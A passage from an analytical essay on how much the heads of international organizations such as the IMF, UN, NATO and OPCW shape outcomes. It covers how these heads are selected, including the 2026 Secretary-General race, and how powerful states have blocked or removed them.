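If a managing director's politics had no effect, the average number of labour conditions would still differ from one managing director to the next, because they faced different crises. Any of the 15 possible pairs of the six managing directors (6 × 5 ÷ 2) could have the two lowest averages. If each pair is equally likely, the two left-wingers would have the lowest averages by chance one time in 15, or 6.7 per cent of the time. Social scientists usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent, so even if the two left-wingers did have the lowest averages, the result would not meet the usual standard.

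Adding more loans would make each managing director's average more precise, but it would not solve this problem because there would still be only six managing directors. Copelovitch and Rickard's calculations allow for loans to the same country being related, but not for loans under the same managing director being related. The second matters more here because every borrower had the same managing director at any given time.

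The one-in-15 figure applies to an additional check in which Copelovitch and Rickard used only party labels. It does not apply to their main results, which use the manifesto scores and so draw finer distinctions than left and right. The probability of all six averages falling by chance in exactly the order the manifesto scores predict is one in 720. The actual order did not quite match, since Lagarde had the lowest left-wing score but conditions were toughest under Köhler. The scores also rank de Rato, a Spanish conservative, as further left than either of the Socialists. Copelovitch and Rickard explain that Spain's conservatives have been more liberal than their French and German counterparts, but the ranking still seems a strange description of his politics.

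The IMF has had so few managing directors that a single change in its rules can look like the effect of one person's ideology. In 2009, for example, the IMF stopped using one type of binding condition for structural reforms, which include many changes to labour law. Strauss-Kahn supported the change and may deserve some of the credit, but the IMF had been under pressure for years to ask less of borrowers.

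More data on heads are becoming available. In *Glass Ceilings, Glass Walls, and Glass Cliffs*, Lee, Jackson and Lipscy (2025) collected data on 2,030 heads of 400 organizations between 1966 and 2019 and used them to study who gets appointed. They found that women remain heavily underrepresented and that there is little sign that organizations are more likely to appoint women after a scandal or crisis. They did not measure what the heads achieved, but other researchers could combine their data with records of budgets or decisions to compare hundreds of heads instead of six.

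### Mission chiefs: stronger evidence from below the head

The most convincing study of individuals at the IMF is about mission chiefs, the middle managers who lead the small teams that negotiate loans with particular countries. A mission chief usually works on one country for two or three years and then moves to another. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis, in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (2024), traced the careers of 835 mission chiefs between 1980 and 2016 and classified 15,790 loan conditions.

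Lang and colleagues borrowed their method from research on judges. If a judge gives longer sentences than colleagues for similar crimes, and does the same in a new court, the judge is probably the reason. Lang and colleagues estimated how demanding each mission chief had been in other countries, allowing for each country's economy and the year. They then used this estimate to predict the conditions in the country where the chief was working. Their main test covered 198 chiefs who had each worked on at least three missions.

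IMF mission chiefs who had been one standard deviation more demanding than average in other countries set 6 to 7 per cent more conditions, or about two extra per loan. Their policy preferences also carried over from country to country. Chiefs who had favoured tax increases by a similar margin set about 13 per cent more conditions of that kind, and those who had favoured market reforms set about 5 per cent more conditions requiring them. Chiefs had no clear effect on limits on public spending, which most IMF loans include anyway.

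In Haiti, a chief with left-leaning habits ran the 2006 loan without requiring any market reforms. A right-leaning successor arrived in 2007 and added five conditions on privatizing the port, an industrial park, the telephone company and a bank. When another left-leaning chief took over in 2008, there was one such condition that year and none the next.

The IMF does not assign mission chiefs at random, but Lang and colleagues found that a country's economic or political situation did not predict the type of chief it would get. Because of this, and because their data include the same chief in several countries and several chiefs in the same country, their evidence is much stronger than that from any study of managing directors.

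Lang and colleagues also found a significant effect in the half of countries less aligned with the United States (an estimated 0.115), but not in the other half (0.064). They concluded that staff have more freedom when the IMF's most powerful member is less interested. This is plausible, but their figures do not establish it, because both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be the same.

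These results show that the IMF's rules leave room for personal judgement, even in an organization known for discipline, but also that the managing director does not get uniform results from the staff. Lang and colleagues think it unlikely that the people who assign mission chiefs know much about the chiefs' views. If they are right, a managing director who wanted gentler loans could not easily send sympathetic chiefs to the countries that needed them.

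### Whether heads help their own countries

Heads might also use their influence over hiring to favor people from their own country. A study of 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022 compared the number of professional staff from each country before and after one of its nationals became head or deputy head. Countries gained staff when one of their nationals held either post: a country with 100 professionals in an agency would have about 104 a year later, if nothing else changed. The study found no clear effect on clerical and support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally.

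The study comes closer to showing cause and effect than a simple comparison of countries, which could mislead because rich countries get more of both leadership posts and jobs. It follows the same country in the same agency over time, and the country's staff numbers were not already rising unusually fast before the appointment. The authors calculate that a country could gain about 20 per cent more staff over five years, although some of their estimates suggest that the effect shrinks after it first appears.

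These gains may have causes other than favouritism. Governments gave more money to agencies that their nationals led, and donors often have a say in who works on the projects they pay for. News reports also recorded more co-operation between those agencies and the leaders' home countries. Countries that often voted with the leader's country at the UN gained staff as well. Because the study combines heads with their deputies, it cannot isolate the head's effect. It also does not show whether the additional staff changed any policies.

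### Theories of when heads succeed

Other researchers have tried to explain, without statistics, how heads gain influence. Michael Schroeder's 2014 framework, like earlier work going back to Cox, treats the job as partly managerial, partly diplomatic and partly political. In this view, a head's informal contacts matter as well as formal authority. This helps explain why a good manager such as Sir Eric Drummond might have had less influence than Thomas, who spent much of his time persuading governments.

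*Theorizing the role of executive heads in international organizations*, by Hall and Woods, describes legal, resource and bureaucratic constraints on heads. Some heads have loosened these constraints. Hammarskjöld found legal authority in vague resolutions, McNamara found new lenders, and James Wolfensohn moved World Bank managers out of Washington. These examples illustrate the theory but do not test it, and the people Hall and Woods interviewed may be inclined to remember what they overcame. A test would also need to include heads who tried to loosen the constraints and failed, and the researcher would have to judge how strong each constraint was without knowing whether the head succeeded.

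How much a bureaucracy constrains its head depends partly on whether staff believe in their work. In *Talk from the Top*, von Billerbeck argues that heads are well placed to persuade staff of its value because they have high status inside the organization and can introduce or revive a story about its purpose. This is also a theory, but it fits McNamara's speeches about poverty and Gro Harlem Brundtland's confidence that WHO should speak for global health.

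Staff influence can also undermine a decision. Ege and colleagues (2021) studied civil servants at the International Labour Organization and WHO and found that governments may not carry out a decision if they think officials had too much to do with it. A head who wins an argument in Geneva may therefore still not get the decision carried out in member countries.

### Protecting an organization: Stoltenberg at NATO

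A head can also matter by preventing something, which is even harder to measure than causing a change. Jens Stoltenberg, a former prime minister of Norway, was Secretary General of NATO, the Western military alliance, from October 2014 to October 2024. During Donald Trump's first term as US president, Stoltenberg had to deal with the possibility that the United States, NATO's most powerful member, would leave.

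Trump complained that NATO's other members spent too little on defence, and at a summit in Brussels in July 2018 he threatened that the United States would go its own way unless they paid more. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, agreed that they should spend more and publicly gave Trump credit when they did. In January 2019 he told Fox News that Trump was having an impact, and that the other members would have added $100 billion by the end of 2020. Many of them had started to raise spending after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but the figure let Trump claim the increase as his own success.

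Leonard Schuette, a political scientist who interviewed NATO and national officials, argued in 2021 that Stoltenberg had been critical to NATO's survival. In his account, Stoltenberg helped change Trump's attitude to the spending dispute and helped maintain the alliance's firm policy towards Russia. Interviews are a good way to find out what happened in private meetings, but interviewees may give a respected colleague too much credit.

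Other people were also working to keep the United States in NATO. Most members of Congress supported the alliance, as did Trump's defence secretary, James Mattis. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, pressed the other governments to finish the 2018 summit's joint declaration before Trump arrived, so that he could not reject it at the last minute. It is also unclear whether Trump would have left the alliance. Stoltenberg probably reduced the risk, but nobody can say by how much.

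Stoltenberg's successor, Mark Rutte, a former Dutch prime minister, has also praised Trump lavishly. In June 2025, NATO's members agreed to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035. If both heads flattered Trump for the same reason, the job may explain the approach better than Stoltenberg's own judgement does. But governments chose experienced politicians both times, and a less skilful head might have used the same approach badly.

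The World Trade Organization (WTO) did worse under similar pressure. Its Director-General, Roberto Azevêdo, could not keep the United States from blocking appointments of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. Stoltenberg may have been the better diplomat, but the United States could block these appointments just by withholding its consent, whereas leaving NATO would have meant an open break that many of Trump's own supporters in Congress opposed.

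### The conditions that seem to help

Five conditions come up repeatedly in studies of heads: a crisis, a vague mandate, divided or indifferent great powers, resources that governments do not control, and personal skill. They often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which matters most. The Suez crisis, for example, combined an emergency, a loosely worded request to Hammarskjöld, and a split between the United States and its main allies. The ratings below are therefore judgements about the evidence for each condition, not about the size of its effect.

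| Condition | Evidence that it helps heads | Main weakness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Hammarskjöld at Suez and Brundtland during SARS took steps that governments might have resisted in calmer times. | Powerful governments also pay more attention in a crisis. Strauss-Kahn lost several arguments during the euro crisis. | Weak and mixed |
| Vague mandate | Hammarskjöld repeatedly used vague requests to create new tasks. Lang and colleagues found that mission chiefs mattered less for conditions that were standard in most loans. | The best cases come from one head, and the statistical evidence is about staff. | Moderate |
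| Divided or indifferent powers | ElBaradei kept his post because other governments would not join the American campaign. Hammarskjöld's method failed in the Congo once a great power strongly objected. | Lang and colleagues did not show a clear difference between countries close to the United States and others. | Moderate, and the best supported of the five |
| Own resources | McNamara expanded lending by borrowing outside the United States. | This is mainly one case, and he still gave in to Congress over money for the poorest countries. | Weak to moderate |
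| Skill | *Executive heads and the role of intergovernmental organizations* links personality to effort. Interviews credit Stoltenberg with helping to keep the United States in NATO. | People tend to call heads skilful after they succeed. Delors failed in 1991 with much the same abilities he had in 1985. | Moderate for effort, weak for results |

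## How heads are chosen and reappointed

Governments can limit a head's independence before the head takes office. States can try to keep out ambitious candidates they fear, so some of these posts go only to people whom powerful states will tolerate. Once in office, a head who hopes for a second term or a bigger job elsewhere has a reason not to offend the governments that will decide. Gro Harlem Brundtland in 2003 and Tedros in July 2022 took some of their boldest decisions at WHO when they no longer needed anyone's vote. A ban on second terms would remove the hope of reappointment but would not change who gets the job.

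### The rules in six organizations

| Post | Who nominates | Who decides | Veto | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | One or more member states | The Security Council recommends a candidate by at least 9 of 15 votes, and the General Assembly appoints | Yes, for each of the five permanent members | Five years, renewable; by custom no more than two terms |
| Director General, International Atomic Energy Agency | Member states | The Board of Governors, by two-thirds, with the approval of the General Conference of all members | No | Four years, renewable without limit |
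| Director-General, World Health Organization | Member states | The Executive Board nominates up to three candidates, and the World Health Assembly elects one by secret ballot | No | Five years, renewable once |
| President, World Bank | Member governments, through the executive directors | The executive directors, whose votes depend mainly on shareholdings | No | Five years, renewable |
| Managing Director, International Monetary Fund | The Fund's governors or executive directors | The executive board, with votes weighted by members' financial shares | No | Five years, renewable |
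| President, European Central Bank | Finance ministers of the euro countries | Leaders of the euro countries, by qualified majority, after consulting the European Parliament and the bank's Governing Council | No | Eight years, not renewable |

The UN is the only organization where one government can formally block a candidate whom everyone else supports. Even the United States needs allies to stop a candidate at the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Bank.

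The UN Charter does not fix the Secretary-General's term. The General Assembly set a renewable five-year term in 1946 and left itself and the Security Council free to change it, according to *Power, Process and Participation* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council. Governments could therefore limit Secretaries-General to a single term without amending the Charter.

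### Posts reserved for particular countries

Since the 1940s, governments have always chosen an American as president of the World Bank and a European as managing director of the IMF, although no treaty requires it. In 2012 Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, Nigeria's finance minister and a former managing director of the Bank, lost to the American nominee, Jim Yong Kim, who had never run a finance ministry or a bank. A custom like this discourages strong candidates from other countries and makes one government's support more important than everyone else's. It may also give that government a stake in the organization's success, which can help a bank that needs new capital.

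Some governments also treat certain senior UN posts below the Secretary-General as their own. French nationals have run peacekeeping since 1997, and British nationals have run humanitarian affairs since 2007. The General Assembly declared in 1992 that no state should monopolize senior posts, but a Secretary-General needs French and British support to get the job, which makes it hard to apply that rule to France and Britain.

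Many governments want the post of UN Secretary-General to rotate among regions. Security Council Report counts eight terms served by Western Europeans, two by Latin Americans and none by Eastern Europeans. Governments disagree about whether rotation is a principle, a courtesy or neither. John Bolton, the US ambassador to the UN in 2006, wrote that Asian countries had backed a second term for Kofi Annan in return for African support for an Asian successor. In 2016 most people thought it was Eastern Europe's turn, but the Security Council chose António Guterres of Portugal.

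### Selection by merit

In 2015 a World Economic Forum council and Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government published *Effective Leadership in International Organizations*. The study argued for choosing heads through open, merit-based procedures and assessing their performance in office. It mainly reviewed how organizations choose and supervise their heads, and did not test whether heads who win open contests perform better.

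In 2016 the UN tried a more open procedure, with public hearings and a published list of candidates. Simonoff (2025), in *The Process for Selecting the Secretary-General of the United Nations*, calls the contest a resounding success and argues that its openness helped governments accept António Guterres, a man from Western Europe, when many had expected a woman from Eastern Europe. Security Council Report's interviews after the vote also suggested that Council members had put the candidates' qualities ahead of regional rotation. This is some evidence that hearings help a strong candidate. But the reforms did not change the veto, so any of the five permanent members could still have blocked Guterres.

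### The 2026 contest at the UN

General Assembly resolution 79/327 of September 2025 set the procedure for choosing Guterres's successor. Each member state may nominate one candidate, who must publish a statement of aims and disclose who is paying for the campaign. The candidates then take questions from the president of the Assembly and any member state in webcast hearings. IISD's *Two More UN Secretary-General Candidates Face Member States* reports that four candidates appeared in April 2026 and that two later nominees had hearings after that. While negotiating the resolution, governments discussed asking the Security Council to recommend several candidates, or holding a poll in the Assembly, but did not agree on either.

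Candidates for UN Secretary-General do not need their own government's support. Tonga nominated Ivonne Baki and Antigua and Barbuda nominated María Fernanda Espinosa, both former ministers in Ecuador. Losing that support can still hurt a candidacy. Chile, Brazil and Mexico jointly nominated Michelle Bachelet, a former Chilean president, in February. Chile withdrew its backing in March, two weeks after its new president took office, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. Bachelet later left the race.

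The Security Council narrows the list of candidates through straw polls, which are informal secret ballots. Each of the 15 members marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion", and may encourage as many as it likes. In some rounds the permanent members use ballots of a different colour, which shows how many of them oppose a candidate but not which ones. The Council does not publish the results, but they usually leak within minutes.

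This method grew out of a deadlock in 1981. China was blocking a third term for Kurt Waldheim, and Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania also faced vetoes. After 16 rounds the Council's president, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, persuaded both men to step aside and asked members which of the other candidates they would discourage. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru won. Otunnu is a candidate in 2026, and in the tenth poll all five permanent members discouraged him, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026).

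The Security Council held its first straw poll on the candidates for secretary-general on 30 July. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reports that the Council used coloured ballots in the sixth round, on 16 October, but returned to identical ones in the seventh, on 30 October. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had just entered the race, and the identical ballots meant that for one round nobody could tell whether the Council members who opposed her had vetoes.

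The Straits Times' *Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains deadlocked* (2026) gives the leading candidates' results in the tenth poll, on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica who heads the UN's trade and development body, had 11 votes in favour and 4 against, but two of those against were from permanent members. Nusseibeh had 8 in favour and 5 against, including one permanent member. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador, had 8 in favour and 7 against, including two permanent members, and Rafael Grossi of the nuclear agency had 7 in favour and 8 against, including three. Wagenheim's *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls* (2026) counts three permanent members against Rodrigues-Birkett, but two is more likely because Enikos reports that the other three permanent members supported her.

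Grynspan had two more votes than she needed but still could not win. Fewer members supported Nusseibeh, but she was closer to winning. She would have nine votes and no veto against her if the one permanent member opposing her switched to supporting her. If it only stopped opposing her, she would still be one vote short.

Nobody outside the Council knows for certain which members are blocking which candidates. Diplomats told the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026) that Russia and the United States opposed Grynspan and that China opposed Nusseibeh. But a diplomat cited in Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor* thought Nusseibeh's opponent was Britain. A permanent member can end a candidacy without giving a reason, so the public cannot tell whether it objected to the candidate's ability, her country or her independence.

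Espinosa withdrew the day after the poll, leaving seven candidates. Cyprus Mail's *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground* (2026) quotes two unnamed diplomats who thought Nusseibeh was close to winning. Human rights groups object to her candidacy because her government is accused of arming a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war, an accusation it denies. Liberia took over the Council's presidency for December, and its ambassador had not set a date for an eleventh poll, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Seeks Breakthrough On Next UN Secretary General*.

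Guterres's term ends on 31 December, and the Charter has no rule for what happens if nobody has been chosen to replace him. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, has raised the possibility of a caretaker, who would probably be weaker than any elected head because governments could end or renew the arrangement every few months. There is a precedent for extending the term instead. In 1950, when the Council could not agree, the Assembly voted 46 to 5 to extend Trygve Lie's term by three years on its own authority, but the Soviet Union treated the extension as illegitimate.

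### How a veto filters candidates

Because any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate, the process favours people to whom none of them strongly objects. If each member independently has a 70 per cent chance of accepting a bold candidate and a 90 per cent chance of accepting a cautious one, the bold candidate gets past all five about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵) and the cautious one about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Modest differences in acceptability to each government can therefore greatly affect who can win. These figures are only an illustration, since real governments bargain and copy their allies.

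The permanent members' vetting of candidates does not always work as they intend. In 1953 they accepted Dag Hammarskjöld as Secretary-General, expecting a capable, unobtrusive administrator. A career in a national civil service gives little indication of how someone will act when a resolution is vague and the Council is divided.

The veto also has a serious defence. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a think tank on conflict prevention, says in The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) that a messy process may be necessary to get a leader the big powers will listen to. A Secretary-General whom Russia or the United States had opposed from the start would struggle to mediate in a war involving either country. But no permanent member discouraged Guterres in the final poll of 2016, and he later fell out with both countries, so their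 initial consent made them willing to listen to him for a while at most.

### A nuclear inspector as a candidate

Rafael Grossi has been a candidate for UN secretary-general since November 2025 while continuing to run the International Atomic Energy Agency. The permanent members of the Security Council can veto his candidacy, and they care a great deal about his findings. Russia occupies the Zaporizhzhia plant, where his inspectors work. The United States, Britain and France have pressed for a hard line on Iran's nuclear programme, and Russia and China have resisted it.

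Resolution 79/327 says that candidates with posts in the UN system "should consider suspending their work" during the campaign, to avoid conflicts of interest. An earlier draft was firmer and "requested" them to suspend their activity, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *South Africa and Romania circulate strong foundation to improve Secretary-General selection process*. Grynspan also runs a UN body, but it mostly does research and gives advice on trade, and does not decide whether governments have kept their promises about nuclear material.

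There is no good evidence that Grossi has changed a finding to win votes. In 2022, three years before he became a candidate, his agency was already avoiding saying who had shelled Zaporizhzhia. Iran's limits on inspections are enough to explain the alarming wording of his November 2026 report. If he was trying to please the Council, he did not succeed, since his votes in favour fell from nine in late October to seven a month later.

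Grossi's conflict of interest is a problem even if he has behaved perfectly. Any government that dislikes one of his findings can now say he wrote it to win a vote. He also has a reason to choose vague wording, because a clear statement on Iran would please some permanent members of the Security Council and offend others. If he had stepped aside, a deputy could have signed the reports, but the agency would have lost its chief negotiator during a crisis.

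The same problem arises when a head seeks another term, as Mohamed ElBaradei did at the International Atomic Energy Agency while he was reporting on Iran. Any agency head who can seek reappointment will eventually have to judge the conduct of a state that votes on it.

### The case for a single term

Brian Urquhart and Erskine Childers, two former UN officials, proposed a single seven-year term for the Secretary-General in *A World in Need of Leadership* (1990). A head who could not be reappointed would have no reason to court the Security Council's permanent members for a second term, and seven years would be long enough to carry out a plan. Ban Ki-moon, who served two terms, endorsed the idea before the Council in December 2025, saying that the present system leaves Secretaries-General "overly dependent" on the permanent members.

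Governments have considered limiting the Secretary-General to a single term several times. Security Council Report found that a seven-year limit had strong initial support in a working group in the mid-1990s. The group dropped the subject in 1996 because US opposition to a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali had made it too controversial. Liechtenstein and Costa Rica revived the single-term proposal in 2015 and 2016 without success. A proposal for a single, longer term was also dropped from the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *Resolution ushers in significant reforms despite missed opportunities*. In 2025 the permanent members apparently would not accept any of the proposals on the length of the term, as one would expect if reappointment gives them influence.

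Baki has proposed a single five-year term. According to Infokava, she argues that it would free the next Secretary-General to take hard decisions and that five years is enough to reform the UN. She had one vote in favour and thirteen against in the tenth poll, so the Council is unlikely to try her idea soon. Her proposal would also shorten the time in office by more than Urquhart and Childers's would. Most Secretaries-General have served about ten years, and a new one needs months to appoint a team and learn which governments will help.

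### Evidence from judges

Researchers have studied how reappointment affects judges much more closely than how it affects executive heads. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon examined 22,095 criminal sentences in Pennsylvania, where trial judges must periodically ask voters to keep them in office. They found that judges gave longer sentences as their own elections approached, and attributed at least 1,800 additional years of imprisonment to this effect. The judges' personalities cannot easily explain the pattern, because the same judges were deciding similar cases at different points in their terms.

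The European Court of Human Rights is a closer comparison, because governments nominate its judges, who then rule on cases against governments. Erik Voeten found some evidence in 2008 that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments. Two years later the court replaced renewable six-year terms with a single nine-year term. Øyvind Stiansen compared judges' behaviour under the two rules and concluded in 2022 that non-renewable terms had made judges more independent of their own governments.

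These studies make it likely that the hope of reappointment also influences executive heads. A single term would probably have less effect on heads than on judges, because a judge needs little from a government after ruling against it, while a head still needs its money, troops or permission to enter the country. In June 2016 Ban removed a Saudi-led military coalition from a UN list of forces that kill and maim children in war. He said publicly that he had faced threats to cut off funding for UN programmes. He was in the last year of his second term, so he cannot have done it to win reappointment.

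A single-term limit also doesn't stop heads from wanting another job. Horst Köhler left the IMF in 2004 to run for president of Germany, and Christine Lagarde left it in 2019 for the European Central Bank. In 1946 the UN General Assembly advised governments not to offer a retiring Secretary-General a post in which confidential information might embarrass other members. The advice was not binding and covered only the period immediately after retirement. A ban lasting several years would be more effective, but it might put off able candidates in their fifties.

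### What accountability would cost

The hope of reappointment can also make people work harder for those they serve. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011), James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose found faster economic growth and lower taxes and borrowing costs under American state governors who could run again than under those barred by term limits. Governors who had won re-election also did better than those in their first term, partly because voters had removed some of the weaker ones. A single term would give up both advantages and leave a poor head in office for seven years instead of five.

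How much this matters depends on who decides on reappointment. A governor answers to all the voters in the state, but a Secretary-General who wants a second term must above all avoid offending the five governments that can veto it. Reappointment at the UN also hasn't usually been much of a test of performance. In 2021 Guterres was the only candidate whom any government had nominated, and the Security Council recommended him by acclamation. The UN would therefore lose fairly little accountability by adopting a single term. WHO would lose more, because all its members vote on the Director-General by secret ballot and no government has a veto.

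The European Central Bank shows that a powerful body can work with a head who cannot be reappointed. But its president has a fairly precise task, keeping prices stable, which anyone can check against the inflation figures, and the bank earns its own income. The UN Secretary-General has no comparable target, so a bad one would be harder to recognize. The Secretary-General also depends on governments for money, so a single term would protect the office less.

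## How powerful states block or remove heads

A single-term limit would stop governments from punishing heads by refusing them a second term. Governments could still refuse to deal with a head, vote the head out in mid-term, withhold money, or impose sanctions on the head personally.

### Refusing to recognize a head: Trygve Lie

Trygve Lie, a Norwegian politician, became the first UN Secretary-General in 1946 with Soviet approval. He lost it in 1950 by supporting the American-led defence of South Korea. In *Chief Administrator or Political 'Moderator'?*, Barnes (2019) argues that Lie stayed within his powers under the Charter but worked very closely with the US delegation. In July 1950, for example, the Americans persuaded him to appeal for ground troops in his own name. Britain and France complained that he had not consulted them, and the Americans did not explain their part in the appeal.

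The Soviet Union vetoed a new term for Lie in October, its 46th veto by the count in TIME's *International*. After the General Assembly extended his term anyway, the Soviet government refused to recognize him as Secretary-General. This limited his work but did not end it. In June 1951 he circulated a memorandum proposing that the commanders in Korea negotiate a purely military ceasefire, and the Soviet ambassador soon made much the same proposal on UN radio. Although the Soviet government was willing to use his idea, Barnes thinks Lie later exaggerated his part, since Washington and Moscow had been moving towards talks for two months.

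Lie resigned on 10 November 1952, less than two years into the extension. According to Papers Past's *Trygve Lie Resigns*, he gave personal reasons but also said that a successor chosen unanimously by the five permanent members might do better. The boycott was probably the main reason he resigned, but Urquhart notes in *Character Sketches* that Senator Joseph McCarthy and others on the American right were also attacking him. A state can boycott a head without any other state's vote, but this boycott took two years and may not have succeeded without the American attacks.

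### Vetoing a second term: Boutros Boutros-Ghali

The United States ended Boutros Boutros-Ghali's time as Secretary-General much faster. A day-by-day chronology by Global Policy Forum, an advocacy group sympathetic to him, dates the Clinton administration's decision to early April 1996 at the latest. Republicans were attacking the UN in an election year, and Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian, had been complaining publicly that the United States did not pay its dues. In May he angered Washington again by releasing a report that cast doubt on Israel's claim that it had shelled a UN post in Lebanon by accident. The report may have hardened the decision, but it came too late to cause it.

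American officials said they wanted an administrator who would reform the UN. Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador, told the Security Council that Boutros-Ghali had lost the confidence of Congress (Deseret News, *U.S. Vetoes a Second Term for U.N. Secretary General*, 1996).

The United States tried to avoid using its veto against Boutros Boutros-Ghali. In April it reportedly offered him one extra year. On 17 November, according to Global Policy Forum, Albright offered him a foundation in Geneva and the title "Secretary General Emeritus". He refused both offers. Two days later the Council voted 14 to 1 for a second term, with no abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Nominate Secretary-General for Second Term* (1996). The United States had asked for a secret ballot, presumably so that other members could oppose him discreetly, but no other member did.

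The veto stopped Boutros-Ghali, but the United States still needed a replacement whom others would accept. African governments at first refused to name anyone else. US officials warned them that the post might go to another region, and at the end of November the chairman of the Organization of African Unity told governments to submit more names. Boutros-Ghali suspended his candidacy in early December. Kofi Annan of Ghana, who ran UN peacekeeping, soon led the straw polls. France alone blocked him until it dropped its opposition on 13 December. The United States, which had been completely isolated less than four weeks earlier, now had a Secretary-General it liked.

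### Dismissal in mid-term: José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check that members destroy their chemical weapons. In May 2000, a year early, the members renewed his appointment by acclamation until May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* lists the American charges, which included poor financial management, a lack of transparency, negligence and destroying staff morale. Bustani disputed them.

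Bustani believed the real reason was that he had been encouraging Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have let his inspectors into the country. He thought Washington feared that inspections would weaken its case for war. The timing fits his account, and John Bolton, who led the campaign against him, strongly supported removing Saddam Hussein. But the OPCW also had serious money problems in 2001, so the complaints about management were not simply a pretext. Either motive would have been enough for the campaign, and the tribunal did not decide between them.

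In March, the United States first asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. The motion received 17 votes in favour and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, well short of the required two-thirds of all Council members. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

The Conference needed two-thirds of the votes cast to remove Bustani, and abstentions did not count. The 48 votes for removal were therefore 87 per cent of the votes counted, although they came from fewer than half of the governments taking part. Bustani said the United States had threatened to withhold its contribution if he stayed. By abstaining, a government could avoid endorsing the charges against him without risking a quarrel with Washington or the loss of US funding for the organization.

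### Why winning in court did not restore Bustani

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that the Conference's decision was political, not administrative. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that ending an official's fixed term early was an administrative decision even if the reasons were political.

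The tribunal found the dismissal unlawful. The stated reason, a "lack of confidence", was extremely vague. If governments could dismiss a head whenever they liked, a fixed term would no longer protect the head's independence. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only if the head could first present a defence to an independent and impartial body.

The tribunal set aside Bustani's dismissal and ordered the OPCW to pay him what he would have earned until May 2005, less anything he had received on leaving. It also awarded him 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 for costs. He had asked for a million euros in moral damages, which he meant to give to the OPCW's work in developing countries.

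Bustani did not ask for his job back. By the time the tribunal delivered its judgment in July 2003, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had been Director-General for a year and the United States had invaded Iraq. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case, points out that an executive head is an employee but also holds a political office. A tribunal can compensate the employee, but it cannot make governments co-operate with a head they have just voted out or make the United States pay its dues. The damages were also a weak deterrent, because the OPCW, not the government that had led the campaign, had to pay them.

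### Withholding money: the International Labour Organization in 1970

Wilfred Jenks, a British lawyer, became Director-General of the ILO in 1970 and appointed a Soviet official, Pavel Astapenko, as one of his five assistants. George Meany, who led the main American labour federation, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that Astapenko's post was one of the most important in the organization. According to a 1972 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, American trade unionists more widely suspected that the ILO had become a Soviet tool. They also objected to an article in the ILO's bulletin marking the centenary of Lenin's birth.

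Congress refused to pay the second half of that year's US dues, about $3.7 million. The State Department had opposed the cut. George Hildebrand, another official who testified, would have preferred to threaten a cut. He may have been right, since a head who is only threatened with a cut can still avoid it by giving way. Astapenko kept his post, and Jenks remained Director-General until he died in 1973. Jenks could hardly have removed Astapenko without provoking the Soviet Union and conceding that one government could veto his staff.

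After Jenks died, the United States put much heavier pressure on the ILO by leaving it from 1977 to 1980. The loss of its largest contributor helped bring about changes in the organization.

### Backing a rival: Robert Watson

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Its chair leads the experts but does not run a large permanent staff, so the post is only partly like that of an executive head. Robert Watson, a British-born atmospheric scientist who had worked in the Clinton White House, became chair in 1997. In a February 2001 memo, the oil company ExxonMobil asked George W. Bush's White House whether the United States could have him replaced.

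Watson's term was ending, so the Bush administration did not need to dismiss him. It supported Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who won by 76 votes to 49 on 19 April 2002, three days before the OPCW dismissed Bustani. Pachauri might have won without American help, because the United States had only one vote and many developing countries wanted a chair from the developing world.

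### Pressure from staff and shareholders: Paul Wolfowitz

In 2007, the United States defended the president of the World Bank, Paul Wolfowitz. He had been US deputy defense secretary during the invasion of Iraq, and President George W. Bush chose him to run the Bank in 2005. Many staff distrusted him and the advisers he brought with him. His partner, Shaha Riza, already worked at the Bank. The Bank's rules did not allow him to supervise her, so she moved to the State Department on terms he set, including a large pay rise.

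When the details became public in the spring of 2007, the staff association called on Wolfowitz to resign. A group of executive directors concluded in May that he had broken the Bank's rules. He said he had followed the advice of the Bank's ethics committee and acted in good faith. European governments wanted him out. They supplied much of the Bank's funding for the poorest countries, and donors were renegotiating that funding that year. The United States had too few votes to protect him if most other shareholders wanted to end his appointment.

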